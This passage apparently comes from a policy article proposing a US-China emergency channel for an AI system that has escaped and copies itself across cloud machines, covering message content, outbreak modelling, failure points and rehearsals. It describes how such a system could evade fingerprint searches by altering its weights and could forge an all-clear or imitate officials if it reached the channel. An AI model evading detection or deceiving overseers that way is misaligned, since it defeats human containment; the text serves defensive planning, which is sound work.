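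| Hour 8 | Washington sends technical details | File fingerprints, network addresses, the hardware a copy needs, how a running copy behaves, and patches | The weights, training methods and working attack code | Passes the details to cloud companies, which search their machines and patch them |
| Day 2 | Beijing reports back | Number of hosts found, altered versions, and foreign addresses the copies contacted | Owners' names and which sensitive networks the copies reached | Updates its own signatures and checks the new addresses |
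| Day 3 | Washington announces a shutdown of several cloud regions | Start time, length and purpose, with a statement that it is not aimed at China | Which American networks are weakest | Avoids raising its military alert and runs its own clean-up on the same days |
| Every day | Both sides send updates | New signatures, copies found and copies removed | Details of how each side watches its networks | Searches again with the new signatures |
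| After a month without new copies | Both sides propose ending the alert | Date of the last known copy and any stored copies found | Commercial secrets about the model | Lifts restrictions in stages and prepares a joint review |

The first message should contain very little, because every added detail takes time to check. It mainly needs to start the search and reach the Chinese military before someone there notices strange traffic from American addresses. If the escape turns out to be a false alarm, Washington can say so in the next message.

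The technical details are harder to get right. A file fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it lets a cloud company find identical files without knowing anything else about the model. But changing a single number in the weights produces a different fingerprint, so an adaptive system could easily evade the search. If the system had installed a popular open-weight model, as the strongest agents in the Palisade tests did, the fingerprint would also be of little use because it would match every legitimate user's files. Washington would therefore need to describe the system's behaviour as well, such as which addresses a copy contacts and how it starts new copies.

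Singer suggests that when the two countries compare testing methods, they should not explain how they get models to reveal sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could make a model more dangerous. Both limits would also work in an outbreak, because Chinese defenders could find and delete a copy without either kind of information. Singer also wants American officials to consult AI developers closely, so that the officials do not give away secrets by accident. In an emergency, the developer's engineers would probably have to draft the second message, with an official checking it.

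The two-region example shows roughly how much the messages could help. In it, copies in China grew by about 35% a day until Chinese defenders raised their removal rate from 0.2 to 0.6. If they did this two days after the discovery, the number of copies would peak at about 73 and fall below one after six and a half weeks. If they needed ten days, it would peak at about 800 and fall below one after eleven weeks. Each day of delay would prolong the outbreak by four days, so an official who held the second message over a weekend to remove trade secrets could prolong it by more than a week.

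If the system escaped from a Chinese laboratory, the same messages would go in the opposite direction, and the first message would depend on incident reporting inside China. Elmgren and Koh concede that both countries' domestic reporting systems are underdeveloped, but they favor starting to build the channel now because waiting for better reporting systems could take too long.

### Where the channel could fail

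The two governments might disagree about whether an event requires a warning. An American developer could lose track of a few copies of an AI system, find them within an hour and never mention it, while a Chinese official who learned of this later might consider it a broken promise. Clear examples would help more than an abstract definition. The two sides could go through ten past incidents and record for each whether they would have wanted a warning.

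A message could also reach someone who cannot use it. If a trade official in Beijing received a list of file fingerprints on a Saturday night, it might sit in an inbox until Monday. Housing the channel in the trade talks would also expose it to trade disputes. In September Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by only two months, according to ABC News. A separate civilian office would be safer, because a government that walked out of the trade talks over tariffs could abandon a channel housed there too.

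The network carrying the messages might be compromised, as players in the RAND exercises feared. An AI system that could read the channel would learn what defenders were looking for. If it could also write to the channel, it could send a false all-clear or imitate an official's voice in a call. To guard against this, officials could exchange paper codes in person and use them to authenticate each message. The two sides could also set up a second route, such as a radio link, which the first Washington-Moscow hotline had. The institute where Kelly and colleagues work also runs the CATALINK project, which aims to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict.

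The most familiar failure would be that a leader does not answer, as has happened on earlier US-China hotlines. Elmgren and Koh hope that the Cyberspace Administration could pass notifications to technical staff without first sending them up the political chain. They see its closeness to senior leaders as an advantage, but officials who work near the top may be the least willing to act without permission. Beijing could reduce this problem by authorizing duty officers in advance to acknowledge messages and forward the technical contents to cloud companies. Neither step would commit China to a political position, and the search could begin while leaders were still deciding what to say.

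### What rehearsals could test

Rehearsals could expose most of the practical faults, although they could not reproduce the anger of a real crisis and governments tend to hold them when relations are good. The Institute for Security and Technology has run two tabletop exercises that included elements of a loss-of-control incident, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that these revealed a gap in how people understood the consequences. An exercise with participants from two countries would probably reveal a wider gap.

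The simplest test of an incident channel would be to send an unannounced message at three in the morning on a public holiday and measure how long it takes for an engineer to read it. An automatic receipt or a reply from a duty officer would not be enough, because neither would start a search.

In a more demanding test, each government would hide copies of a harmless file on a few hundred rented machines in its own country without telling its cloud companies. The other government would send only the file's fingerprint. The target would be to find and remove the average copy within 40 hours, as Chinese defenders had to in the earlier example. The two governments could then repeat the test with slightly altered files to see how much longer the search took without a matching fingerprint.

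Officials could also replay the July incident one day at a time, with an American and a Chinese team in separate rooms. Each team would write down the day it would have sent a warning and the day it would have expected one. If the Americans chose 20 July, when OpenAI identified its own agents as the cause, and the Chinese chose 11 July, when the break-in began, the two governments would know which definition to work on first.

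Another exercise could cut the main line halfway through, or insert a forged all-clear to test whether anyone checks the code. The last exercise could leave out the senior officials. If the duty officers on each side could still exchange signatures and start a search before their superiors returned, the channel would be fast enough to help on the first day of an outbreak.
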